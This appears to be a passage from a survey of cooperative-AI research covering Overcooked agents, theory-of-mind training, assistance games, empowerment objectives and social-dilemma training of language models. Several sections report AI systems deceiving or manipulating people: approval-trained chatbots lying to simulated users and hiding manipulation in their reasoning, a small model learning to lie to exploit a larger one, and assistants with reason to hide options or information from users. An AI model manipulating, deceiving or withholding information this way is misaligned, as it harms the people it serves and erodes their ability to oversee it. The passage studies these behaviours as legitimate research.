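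Williams and colleagues also let trained models reason in private. Some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but more often the models produced distorted justifications for whatever training had rewarded. Models may therefore manipulate people without planning to, which would make manipulation harder to detect by reading their reasoning.

The usual remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety training improved the model's results on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than before training.

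All the users were simulated, and the signs of vulnerability written into their descriptions were probably easier to spot than those of a real person. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce selective manipulation, but not how often this happens with real users. The model also hadn't practised any cooperative game beforehand, so the manipulation came from the reward for approval rather than from a cooperative skill put to a new use.

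### Does cooperative skill transfer to manipulation?

A stronger version of the skill hypothesis holds that what an agent learns from working with people transfers to manipulation just as easily as to further cooperation. The argument for this is simple. Suppose an agent chooses its action by predicting how its partner will respond:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_b p(b\mid h,a)\,R(a,b)$$

Here p(b | h, a) is the probability that the partner does b, given the history h and the agent's action a, and R is the agent's reward. The partner's interests are not part of p, so p is just as useful if someone replaces R with a reward for the partner's mistakes.

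*Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's course on cooperative AI, describes essentially all capabilities that provide influence over others as dual-use, meaning they can do good or harm. An agent that can commit itself credibly can make promises that others trust, but also threats they have to take seriously. The ability to punish can uphold a social norm or extort money. The course therefore recommends thinking about which capabilities to develop first and which to delay, though it notes that nobody has a clear answer yet.

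*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) reviews research showing that children become more cooperative as their theory of mind develops. But the ringleaders among school bullies also have better theory of mind than their followers, their victims and the children who defend the victims. In simulated negotiations, agents score higher with each added level of reasoning about what others think about what others think, and so on, up to the fifth level. This is good evidence that one ability can serve both helping and harming others. It is much weaker evidence that the ability transfers from one use to the other, because the bullies may have developed their skill by bullying.

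#### Obstacles to transfer

The formula describes an agent that keeps its predictions separate from its goals, as an agent with an explicit planner can. The recurrent agents that Mon-Williams and colleagues trained don't separate the two. A single network turns observations into actions, and its memory holds information that was useful for making soup. The network would need further training to use that information for anything else, though already having it might speed up the training.

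The predictions may also fail when the goal changes. An Overcooked agent learns how partners behave when they share its goal. Those partners have little reason to check what they hear, refuse requests or retaliate, as people do when they suspect that someone is using them. The agent could therefore be poor at predicting suspicious people even if it is excellent at predicting willing partners.

Training in theory of mind may also not generalise far. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about what characters in stories and conversations believe. They rewarded correct answers and trained seven versions of the model, each on a different combination of three question sets. On one of these sets, accuracy rose from 27% to more than 90%. On a fourth set, held out of training, the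 seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, while the untrained model scored 59.2% when asked to reason step by step.

Questions about nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks, should get harder with every level. But after training on one to three levels, the model answered 73.3% of one-level questions correctly and 94.2% of four-level questions, which it had never trained on. Sarangi and Salam concluded that it had learnt patterns in how the stories were written.

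In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) identified such a pattern. In that set of stories, the answer is nearly always the place where the object was when the first-named character left the room. A program that follows this rule without tracking anyone's beliefs gets 95% of all questions right, and 99% of those with three or four levels. Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in four of the eight sets they examined, including all three that Sarangi and Salam used for training.

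They then trained models on the sets without known shortcuts and had them write out their reasoning before answering. This worked better, raising accuracy on one set from 46% to 89%. A model trained only on one-level questions improved from 46% to 74% on two-level questions. Training on a single set also improved accuracy on other sets, but by less. One model went from 67.5% to 70.4% on a second set and from 62.0% to 71.0% on a third, though the gain on the third is hard to interpret because that set has known shortcuts. A model trained to answer without writing out its reasoning fell to 56.8% on the second set.

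Theory-of-mind training can therefore transfer, given the right data, but even transfer from one set of stories to another is limited. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse such training to build manipulative systems. Neither team tested this possibility. Their models answered questions about fictional characters and couldn't influence anyone, so the results show only that improving at one social task doesn't guarantee improving at another. This would also limit how well cooperative skill transfers to new forms of cooperation, so it favours neither cooperation nor manipulation.

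Manipulation may also require abilities that honest cooperation doesn't. Someone who keeps up a deception has to remember what they have said to whom, keep the story consistent, and notice when the other person begins to doubt it. Recognising that another agent is hostile may be easier than deceiving it over a long period, and if so, better partner models could help potential victims more than manipulators. Cicero's weakness at deceit and persuasion fits this view. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained are a reason for caution, however, because their conversations were only one or two exchanges long, so they could earn a thumbs-up by lying about a booking without having to keep up the lie.

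#### What a direct test would look like

To test the stronger claim, researchers could train one of two identical copies of an agent to cooperate with many partners. They would then give both copies two new tasks, one in which they could gain by misleading people and one that required cooperation, and measure how quickly each copy learnt them. The test needs both tasks because "just as easily" is a comparison. If the cooperative training gave an equal head start in both, the skill would be neutral in the sense that the skill hypothesis requires. A head start only in the cooperative task would count against the hypothesis. If the trained agent also did not mislead people when it had the chance and was clearly able to, that would be some evidence of a disposition.

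None of the experiments described so far makes this comparison. Mon-Williams and colleagues never changed the reward, Hong and colleagues changed it only in ways that still benefited the person's team, and Williams and colleagues had no cooperative training to compare with. Jha and colleagues, whose agents learnt to work with strangers by practising in many kitchens, wrote in 2025 that it was unclear and not well studied whether a similar approach could produce a machine able to harm people it had never met.

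## What changes when only the human knows the goal?

The agent that kept people away from the onions had a goal its designers fixed in advance. In an assistance game, the person's goal determines the reward, and the agent has to work out what that goal is.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined such a game for a human and a robot. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and rules that give the probability of each next state. It also has a parameter θ, which here stands for what the person wants. At the start, chance draws θ from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees the result. At each step both players act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. Together they try to maximise

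$$J(\pi_H,\pi_A)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^A_t;\theta)\right]$$

where H stands for the human and A for the agent, and γ discounts later rewards.

The agent shares the human's payoff but not the human's desires. A robot that watches someone in the morning may learn that the person wants coffee, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it shouldn't then want coffee for itself. Its goal is always to get the person whatever they want, and it gets better at this as it learns about θ. Nobody has to reward the agent for learning or the human for teaching, because learning and teaching both raise their shared reward.

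### When it pays to ask or wait

Suppose a person wants either onion or tomato soup, and the agent thinks onion is 60% likely. The right soup is worth 20 points to the person, and the wrong one is worth nothing. If the agent starts on onion soup at once, it can expect 0.6 × 20 = 12 points.

It could instead wait to see which ingredient the person picks up. If the delay costs 1 point and the person's choice matches their goal 90% of the time, waiting is worth 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17. If asking costs 2 points for the interruption and always gets a true answer, it is worth 18. With p as the probability of the agent's best guess and c as the cost of asking, asking beats acting when

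$$20-c>20p\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c<20(1-p)$$

An agent that is 95% sure which soup the human wants should start cooking without asking, since its expected score is 19. In ordinary Overcooked, where both soups might earn the same score, the agent would have no reason to ask.

The same arithmetic can give an agent a reason to let people stop it. If the wrong soup scored −10 instead of 0, starting at once would be worth only 8 points. If the person could switch the agent off whenever it started on the wrong soup, the loss would disappear and the value would return to 12. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains that this benefit depends on the agent being uncertain about what the person wants and treating the decision to switch it off as evidence. An agent that was certain would see no benefit in the off switch.

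Recent work applies this reasoning to requests in conversation. The assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) decides whether to ask a question by estimating how much the answer would help. Its model of the user deliberately differs from the simulated users it meets, since no real assistant has a perfect model. Timing also matters when the assistant only watches. In a block-assembly task in *MindZero* (2026), a helper can't help much if it commits to a guess late, but it can lose a lot by committing early to a wrong one.

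### Teaching and being misunderstood

Watching someone work can be a poor way to learn what they want. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.52. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that saw this would conclude that θ could be anything above one half, and would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, the robot concludes that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on their own work but gains 3.2 from the robot's. Designers should therefore expect people to act differently when they know that a robot is learning from them.

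A robot that doesn't expect this can be impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a tower of two. The person wants a shape that needs the next block at the side. The robot thinks they may want another shape, which needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. It starts with a 25% belief in the person's actual goal. When the person puts a block at the side, a robot that expects them to build as if they were alone raises this to

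$$\frac{0.25\times 1}{0.25\times 1+0.75\times 0.5}=0.4$$

That is still below one half, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had put a block on top instead, the robot would have been even more confident in the wrong goal. Whenever the robot's initial belief in the right shape is below one third, the person cannot prevent this mistake.

To fix this, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes people choose their actions partly to be understood. Someone who wanted the other shape would be clearer putting the block on top, which removes any doubt, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. The robot now gets it right only because its model of the person has changed. The person's move and the robot's goal of helping are the same as before.

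### Partners with private preferences

Overcooked researchers have used part of this idea. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, trained artificial partners that each had a private reward:

$$R_w=\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k$$

Here φ_k records whether an event happened, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and w_k is how much this partner likes or dislikes it. In Hidden-Utility Self-Play, the researchers drew the weights at random, trained a partner for each set, and removed partners that behaved too much alike. They then trained an agent with the remaining partners and some ordinary ones.

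The new agent's training made the most difference in a kitchen where the tomatoes are far away. Onion soup is the efficient choice there, so every partner in a Fictitious Co-Play pool made only onion soup. An agent trained with that pool spoiled tomato soups by adding onions to them. Yu and colleagues paired the new agent and three others, one at a time, with a program that kept putting tomatoes in pots. The new agent's team scored 277.9, while the other teams scored between 15.6 and 23.3.

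Sixty people, split across five kitchens, also took part. They first played freely, then ranked the agents by helpfulness, and they clearly preferred the new one. In the tomato kitchen, when people played for a high score, the new agent was the only one that ever added a tomato to a person's unfinished tomato soup.

This isn't a full assistance game, because the agent's reward was still the ordinary score. It helped with tomato soup because tomato soup earned points. Another test program just kept putting dishes on the counters. The new agent scored well with that program too, but it had no reason to help with the dishes.

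### Building a house without seeing the plan

Full assistance games are hard to solve because the agent has to plan for every goal the person might have. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning methods for a version that the same person and agent play repeatedly. Over time, these methods guarantee about 63% of what the best pair of strategies would earn, and the paper proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. This limit applies to the worst case, so an assistant may still do better in a particular game.

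*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a building game based on Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier experiments had used fewer than 20. The person sees a plan of a house, while the assistant sees only the building site and what the person does. Both earn 1 point for each block placed or removed correctly and lose 1 for each mistake.

With standard reinforcement learning, the assistant learnt to build almost nothing, because an untrained assistant's blocks are mostly wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant could earn more by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

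The AssistanceZero algorithm separates working out the person's plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AssistanceZero's network uses the history of the game to suggest actions and estimate future reward. It also predicts which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next.

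The search tries out a promising action, samples a move for the person from the network's predictions, and works out the result. Because the assistant can't see the plan, the search averages the reward over all the plans that might be right:

$$\hat{R}(h,a^H,a^A)=\sum_{\theta}R(s,a^H,a^A;\theta)\,\hat{p}(\theta\mid h')$$

Here h is the history before these actions and h′ is the history after them. For example, a block that is 80% likely to be right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points, while one that is 40% likely to be right is worth −0.2. Based on immediate reward alone, the assistant should place the first block and hold off on the second. After each batch of games, training adjusts the network to match more closely the search, the rewards earned, and the person's actual moves and the actual plans.

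Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant alongside a model of a human player. They recorded 18 games by five people, trained the model to imitate their play, and added a search so that it built houses at about a human pace. In tests with this model on new houses, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the model's building actions from 245 to 179. A different assistant, trained to predict the model's actions and then imitate an expert human helper, built only 3% and reduced the model's actions by about four.

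In a user study, 16 people each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero's assistant and with an experienced human player. For helpfulness, they rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's assistant 3.1 and the human player 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero's assistant than alone. When someone corrected this assistant by breaking one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them, which impressed participants.

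This assistant's reward depends on the actual plan, so unlike chatbots trained for approval, it gains nothing by fooling the person. But the researchers could compute that reward only because they had the plans. For chatbots, they suggest giving a simulated user a task and having another language model judge whether the conversation completed it. An assistant trained this way would have less reason to fool the user, but it might still gain by fooling the judge.

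The plan also doesn't specify who should place each block, only where it goes. If someone was looking forward to building the roof, the assistant would earn just as many points for finishing it first.

### Keeping a person's options open

An assistant can also help without guessing the goal, by giving people more control over what happens next. Researchers call this control empowerment. *AvE* (2020) was the first work to use the idea successfully to assist real people. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extended it to more complex settings, and rewards the agent for

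$$\mathcal{E}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t I(a^H_t;s^+\mid s_t)\right]$$

where s⁺ is a later state and I is mutual information, which measures how much the person's action reveals about that state. Suppose a person is equally likely to go left or right. If the two choices lead to different places, the mutual information is 1 bit. If boxes block both ways and the person stays put whatever they choose, it is 0. The agent therefore earns reward for moving the boxes, without knowing where the person wants to go.

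In Overcooked, the 2024 method outscored an assistant that acted at random when each was paired with a model that imitated human play. The scores were 91.3 to 69.3 in one kitchen and 8.4 to 6.0 in another. The method also beat one that tried to infer the person's reward. In one game, the agent waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, even though a different pot was nearly full. An agent trained to make soup would probably have filled that one instead. The researchers didn't test their method with real people.

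*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code. These models often start well and then write functions the programmer didn't want. An empowering assistant might write the routine parts and let the programmer decide what comes next.

But people don't always want more control. The 2024 paper gives the example of a couple who have a child and so have fewer choices about where to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised their options might get in their way. The paper's mathematical link between empowerment and reward assumes that a person's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, which isn't true of most people.

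The measure can also miss what makes control useful. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes a problem that earlier researchers found with interfaces. If an assistant randomly swaps what the keys do, each key still has a definite effect, so the information over a single step doesn't change, even though the person loses most of their practical control, at least until they learn the new keys.

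### Is this care or skill?

An assistance game is still a common-payoff game, so playing it well doesn't reveal α any more than delivering soup does. But the payoff now depends on what the person wants, so two people who want different houses get different help. Training on a shared soup score can't teach an agent to tailor its help this way, because the score doesn't depend on what each person wants.

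The designers, however, chose the objective that makes these systems serve the person's goal. AssistanceZero keeps its predictions of the plan separate from its reward, so if someone reversed the reward, the agent could use the same predictions to choose which blocks to remove. The 2024 empowerment paper acknowledges that its objective is just as easy to reverse, and that people could reverse it to handicap political opponents. These systems mostly learn skill, and they help the user because of a reward that someone else can change.

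That regard usually extends only to the user. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one person in small grid worlds that also contained a bystander. The assistants could move boxes, and moving one out of the user's path could put it in the bystander's. The researchers compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. It was lower in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the set-up. The bystander's loss had no effect on the assistants' reward, so they weren't being trained to cause it. More capable assistants didn't always do more damage, and the assistant's objective made a large difference even when the layout stayed the same.

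Adding more people to the reward raises the question of how to weigh them. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, show that known impossibility results about voting apply when a robot serves several people with different goals. People may exaggerate their preferences to get more of what they want, but they have less reason to do so when they express those preferences through choices that affect their own payoffs, because exaggerating lowers those payoffs. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead has the agent maximise a fair combination of the power of everyone affected. The designers again have to decide what counts as fair.

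### Why an assistant with the right goal might hide things

In the cases so far, the person could see everything except the agent's thinking. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which neither player sees everything. It shows that even an assistant that shares the person's goal exactly can have reason to interfere with what the person sees, which means choosing an action that gives the person less information than another action with otherwise identical effects.

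An assistant with the right goal often has reason to be open. In one of their examples, an assistant installs software on a machine that doesn't keep a log, and the installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment that earns 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does better not to run it. If the assistant turns logging on, the person can run the experiment only when the installation worked, and the average rises to 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log reveals its failures.

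The incentive changes when the assistant knows something it can't say. Suppose the person lists the available versions of the software and sees four. Only one is compatible with the rest of the system, and only the assistant knows which. If it can't send a message but can remove items from the list, its best move is to hide the other three, which raises the person's chance of choosing correctly from 25% to 100%.

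Each removal takes away information if the person doesn't know why it happened. But a person who knows the assistant's rule learns more from the short list than from the full one, because the short list shows which version is compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of strategies in which the assistant's overall policy doesn't reduce the information available to a person who knows that policy. They also prove that an assistant that can send unlimited messages without penalty doesn't need to remove anything. In practice, reading messages takes time and people may misunderstand them.

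An assistant might also interfere to learn what someone prefers. In another example, a person is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose for them between an ordinary machine and one with graphics processors. It could make one of the first two look like a graphics machine and see which the person picks. This is harder to defend than shortening the list, because the person acts on a false description and hasn't agreed to a test. If the person and the assistant can send messages freely, the person can state their preference and the assistant doesn't need the trick.

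The remaining incentive comes from human error, and it can exist even when neither player has private information. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model in which people make more mistakes when the options are close in value:

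$$P(\text{better setting})=\frac{e^{\beta v}}{e^{\beta v}+1}$$

Here v is how much better the person expects the better setting to be, and β is how reliably they choose. With β = 1, a person who reads the manual chooses correctly 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7, and averages 3.86 points. With the summary, the expected difference is always 4, so they choose correctly 98% of the time and average 3.93 points. The assistant does slightly better by withholding the manual.

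Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products. The person could see one feature of each product. The assistant could see another feature of some of them and could hide products from the person. The more the assistant knew that the person didn't, the more products it was best to hide. When the simulated person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, in effect choosing for the person.

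The calculation therefore favours taking over when the assistant models the person as choosing badly. If that model is wrong, the assistant will hide options from someone who could have used them well, and the person may never find out, because they can't tell from a list whether the four items missing from it were useful. Emmons and colleagues suggest designing assistants that disclose their interference and let users override it.

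## What do agents learn when their interests conflict?

In a social dilemma each player has its own reward, and an agent that learns only from its own reward usually learns to defect. The prisoner's dilemma used earlier, in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection 1 each, and a lone defector 5 to the cooperator's 0, shows why. When the agent cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q, the agent's expected payoff in a single round is

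$$V=3pq+5(1-p)q+(1-p)(1-q),\qquad \frac{dV}{dp}=-(1+q)$$

The derivative is negative for every q. Reinforcement learning adjusts p to raise V, so it pushes p towards zero however cooperative the partner is.

When a game repeats, agents can score more by cooperating, but an agent can only learn this from a partner that already responds to defection by defecting. Early in training, the partner's next move barely depends on what the agent has just done, so both agents learn to defect, and then neither gains by cooperating alone. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that mutual defection is stable even if the game repeats forever. Both players would score more with tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, but independent learners rarely find it.

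### Language models that became greedy

Language models might do better, since their training text includes much about fairness and trust. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this with models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They trained each model with copies of itself in three ten-round games and rewarded each player for its own score.

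The first game was the prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so that the models wouldn't recognise it. In the second, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players can see all the values. Each player requests a quantity, and if the requests exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to what each player requested.

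In the third game, Trust-and-Split, the players exchange messages and then divide ten coins. Each player privately holds rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Players see each other's hands and requests after each round, so they can discover a lie and respond to it.

If the players always give all ten coins to the player with the winning hand, that player earns 100 in the round and the other earns 0. Each averages 50 as the hands change. But the player with the losing hand can earn more by asking for all ten coins too. Each player then gets five coins, worth 50 to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, and the average falls to 27.5.

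Every model ended at the greedy payoff in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started above that level and drifted down. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly rose above it before falling back, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to greedy play. So only the prisoner's dilemma clearly shows training reducing the models' initial cooperation. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins.

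Agents learnt to lie when their partner was easier to fool. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, which they set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. It sometimes falsely claimed that its scissors beat the other player's rock, which would mean it valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and asked for less. A single training run against GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, had the same outcome.

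This would be manipulation if a person were in GPT-OSS-120B's place, because the false claim serves an end the other player hasn't accepted. Training rewarded the small model only for its coins, not for lying. But the test favours the small model, because it had thousands of games to find a weakness in one fixed partner that couldn't learn from being cheated.

### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues' remedy is a training rule that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, had developed for small networks. The rule uses a quantity called the advantage, A, which measures how much better an action turned out for a player than that player's average from the same position. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if the agent's own advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment uses this quantity instead:

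$$A^{*}_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t$$

A¹_t is the agent's own advantage in the current round, and A²_t is its partner's. The sum in brackets measures how well earlier rounds went for the agent, with recent rounds counting more because γ is below 1. β sets the strength of the added term. The rule encourages actions that benefit the partner after good rounds and actions that hurt the partner after bad ones.

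Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for the partner. If the agent's only earlier advantage was 2, from one round ago, the record is 1.8 and A* is −1 + 0.9 × 1.8 × 3 = 3.86, so training makes cooperation more likely. If the earlier advantage was −2, A* is −5.86 and training makes cooperation less likely.

Duque and colleagues derive the added term from self-interest. They assume that the partner tends to choose the actions with the highest payoff for itself, so the agent can influence the partner by changing which actions those are. The expression multiplying A²_t works like a weight α on the partner's payoff, but it changes from round to round and turns negative when the partner has treated the agent badly. With more than two players, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) adds one such term for each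 other player.

The weight on the added term, β, can be neither too small nor too large. Piche and colleagues found that agents tended to stay greedy when β was small. When it was large, agents could raise the added term by doing badly themselves, because two negative advantages multiply to a positive number.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the resulting agents cooperated with one another and with a program that always cooperates. Against a program that always defects, they lost only the first round and then defected too. The table gives mean scores per round in the other two games. The cooperators in Split No-Comm were programs, and those in Trust-and-Split were models trained to maximise the players' combined score.

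| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

Greedy agents gain little from Advantage Alignment agents but a lot from unconditional cooperators. When researchers trained a new, self-interested model against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the model learnt to cooperate because no other strategy earned a higher reward.

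The row with the cooperators is the most informative about care. Its scores are averages over eight training runs, two of which ended up greedy in each game. If those two played like the greedy agents in the last row, the other six averaged about 131 points to the cooperator's 114 in Split No-Comm, and about 43 each in Trust-and-Split. The successful runs therefore probably still took advantage of a generous partner in Split No-Comm but treated it fairly in Trust-and-Split. Reciprocity easily explains the first result, since the agent has no reason to hold back with a partner who never retaliates.

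The method is also fragile. It worked only with Qwen 2.5 models. When the researchers tried it on Olmo 3, a model from another family, without adjusting the settings, all three runs broke down into malformed text.

### Cooperation through mutual extortion

Advantage Alignment requires the partner's advantages during training. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation without that information by training self-interested agents with a wide variety of partners. Their explanation, which builds on work by Meulemans and colleagues, is that the agents learn to extort one another.

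Extortion here means cooperating just enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the partner, while keeping the larger share. Both teams used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. An extortionate agent might never cooperate after its partner defects, and cooperate 80% of the time after its partner cooperates. Cooperating lowers the partner's score by 1 point now, but it raises the chance that the agent cooperates next round from 0 to 80%, which adds 1.6 points on average. A partner that adapts to earn more points will therefore cooperate every time. It then averages 0.6 points a round, while the agent averages 1.2.

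If both players follow the 80% rule, each gains by returning the other's cooperation more often, because players still give up 1 point each time they cooperate and get 1.6 back. At 100%, the rule is tit-for-tat, and both players earn 1 point a round.

Meulemans and colleagues observed both halves of this process. Agents that could watch their partners learn over many games came to extort simpler learners, even when they started out always defecting. When two of these extorters trained together, they became cooperative. But the process needed simpler learners in the group. Without them, no agent could see how its behaviour changed a learner, and all of them stayed in mutual defection.

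#### One agent in both roles

Weis and colleagues showed that a single agent can be both the extorter and the one that gives in. They trained small recurrent networks in games of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games with another learning agent and half with simple programs, each of which had its own random probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to work out from a partner's moves which kind it was. The learning agents ended up cooperating with each other, although each earned points only for itself.

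The researchers then reproduced the process in stages. They first trained an agent with only the random programs, and it learnt to identify its partner and switch to the best reply within a single game. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learnt to extort it, because an agent that switches to whatever earns the most reward can be pushed into cooperating on poor terms. Finally, they put two extorters together and kept training both. Each pressured the other into cooperating more as the game went on, and training reinforced this until both were largely cooperative.

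Two further experiments support this account. Agents that were told who their partner was at the start of each game ended in mutual defection. An agent that already knows its partner has no need to adapt during the game, so the partner can't pressure it. Removing the random programs also led to defection, because the agents then had little reason to learn to adapt. Overcooked agents also learned to adapt by training with varied partners, but those partners shared the score with them and so had no reason to pressure them.

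Nothing in this process gives an agent any regard for its partner, because its reward is only its own payoff (α is 0 throughout). Partway through training, agents mostly defected against a partner they had identified as a program that didn't play like tit-for-tat. A person who was always generous and never retaliated would probably fare badly with such an agent.

The result also covers only one game and very small networks. Pairs of extorters trained with the more standard of the team's two learning methods moved towards cooperation but sometimes fell back into defection. Weis and colleagues suggest that the mechanism could carry over to language models, which also adapt to what they have seen in a conversation, but the team didn't test any.

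### Writing regard for others into the reward

Designers can instead reward an agent for what happens to others. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula from economics in which an agent dislikes unequal rewards:

$$U_i=r_i-\frac{e}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0)-\frac{g}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0)$$

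N is the number of players. The second term lowers the agent's utility when others are ahead of it, and the third lowers it when the agent is ahead of them. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these effects envy and guilt, and e and g set their strengths.

Guilt discourages defection directly. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this section, a lone defector's 5 points are worth only 5 − 5g, so an agent with g above 0.4 would rather take the 3 points for mutual cooperation. Envy by itself makes cooperation less attractive, because a lone cooperator now suffers from being behind as well as from getting nothing. It helps only if the envious agent can punish the defector.

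Hughes and colleagues tested guilt and envy in two five-player games where agents could fine one another. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river, which earns nothing. Guilt raised cooperation there without fines if enough agents had it, and envy didn't help. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if players pick too many in one place. Envy was much more effective there, even when only one agent in five had it, because that agent fined the others for taking too much.

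In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), McKee and colleagues describe social value orientation, the angle introduced earlier, as a motivation that also works by changing the agent's reward, so the designer chooses the angle before training begins. They found that agents learnt more general and higher-scoring policies in groups with a mixture of angles than in groups where every agent had the same one.

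*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* combines altruism with a dislike of inequality:

$$U=\left(w\,r_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho}+(1-w)\,r_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here w is the weight on the agent's own reward, and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. When w and ρ are both one half, rewards of 5 and 5 are worth 5 to the agent, while rewards of 9 and 1 are worth 4, although the total is the same.

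The researchers trained pairs of these agents in a harder version of Cleanup, in which cleaning fails half the time. Both agents did a fair amount of cleaning in nine of ten runs. In pairs of selfish agents, one always cleaned while the other picked apples. Agents rewarded for the average of both players' scores also divided the work this way in all ten runs, so a common payoff didn't lead them to share the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents shared the cleaning in two runs. The researchers searched for the best setting, which put 70% of the weight on the other agent's reward, well above equal weighting.

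Some designs make an agent's regard for its partners conditional on how they treat it. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024), each agent gives part of its reward to its partners. A partner's share depends on how much better its action was for the agent than the agent expected from that partner, and a partner that does worse than expected gets nothing. Kong and colleagues call this empathy, but it is closer to built-in reciprocity, since the share depends on what the partner does for the agent and not on what the partner needs.

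In all these studies, regard for others is built into the agents. The results show how a given amount of guilt or altruism affects the agents' behavior, but not that training alone would have produced it.

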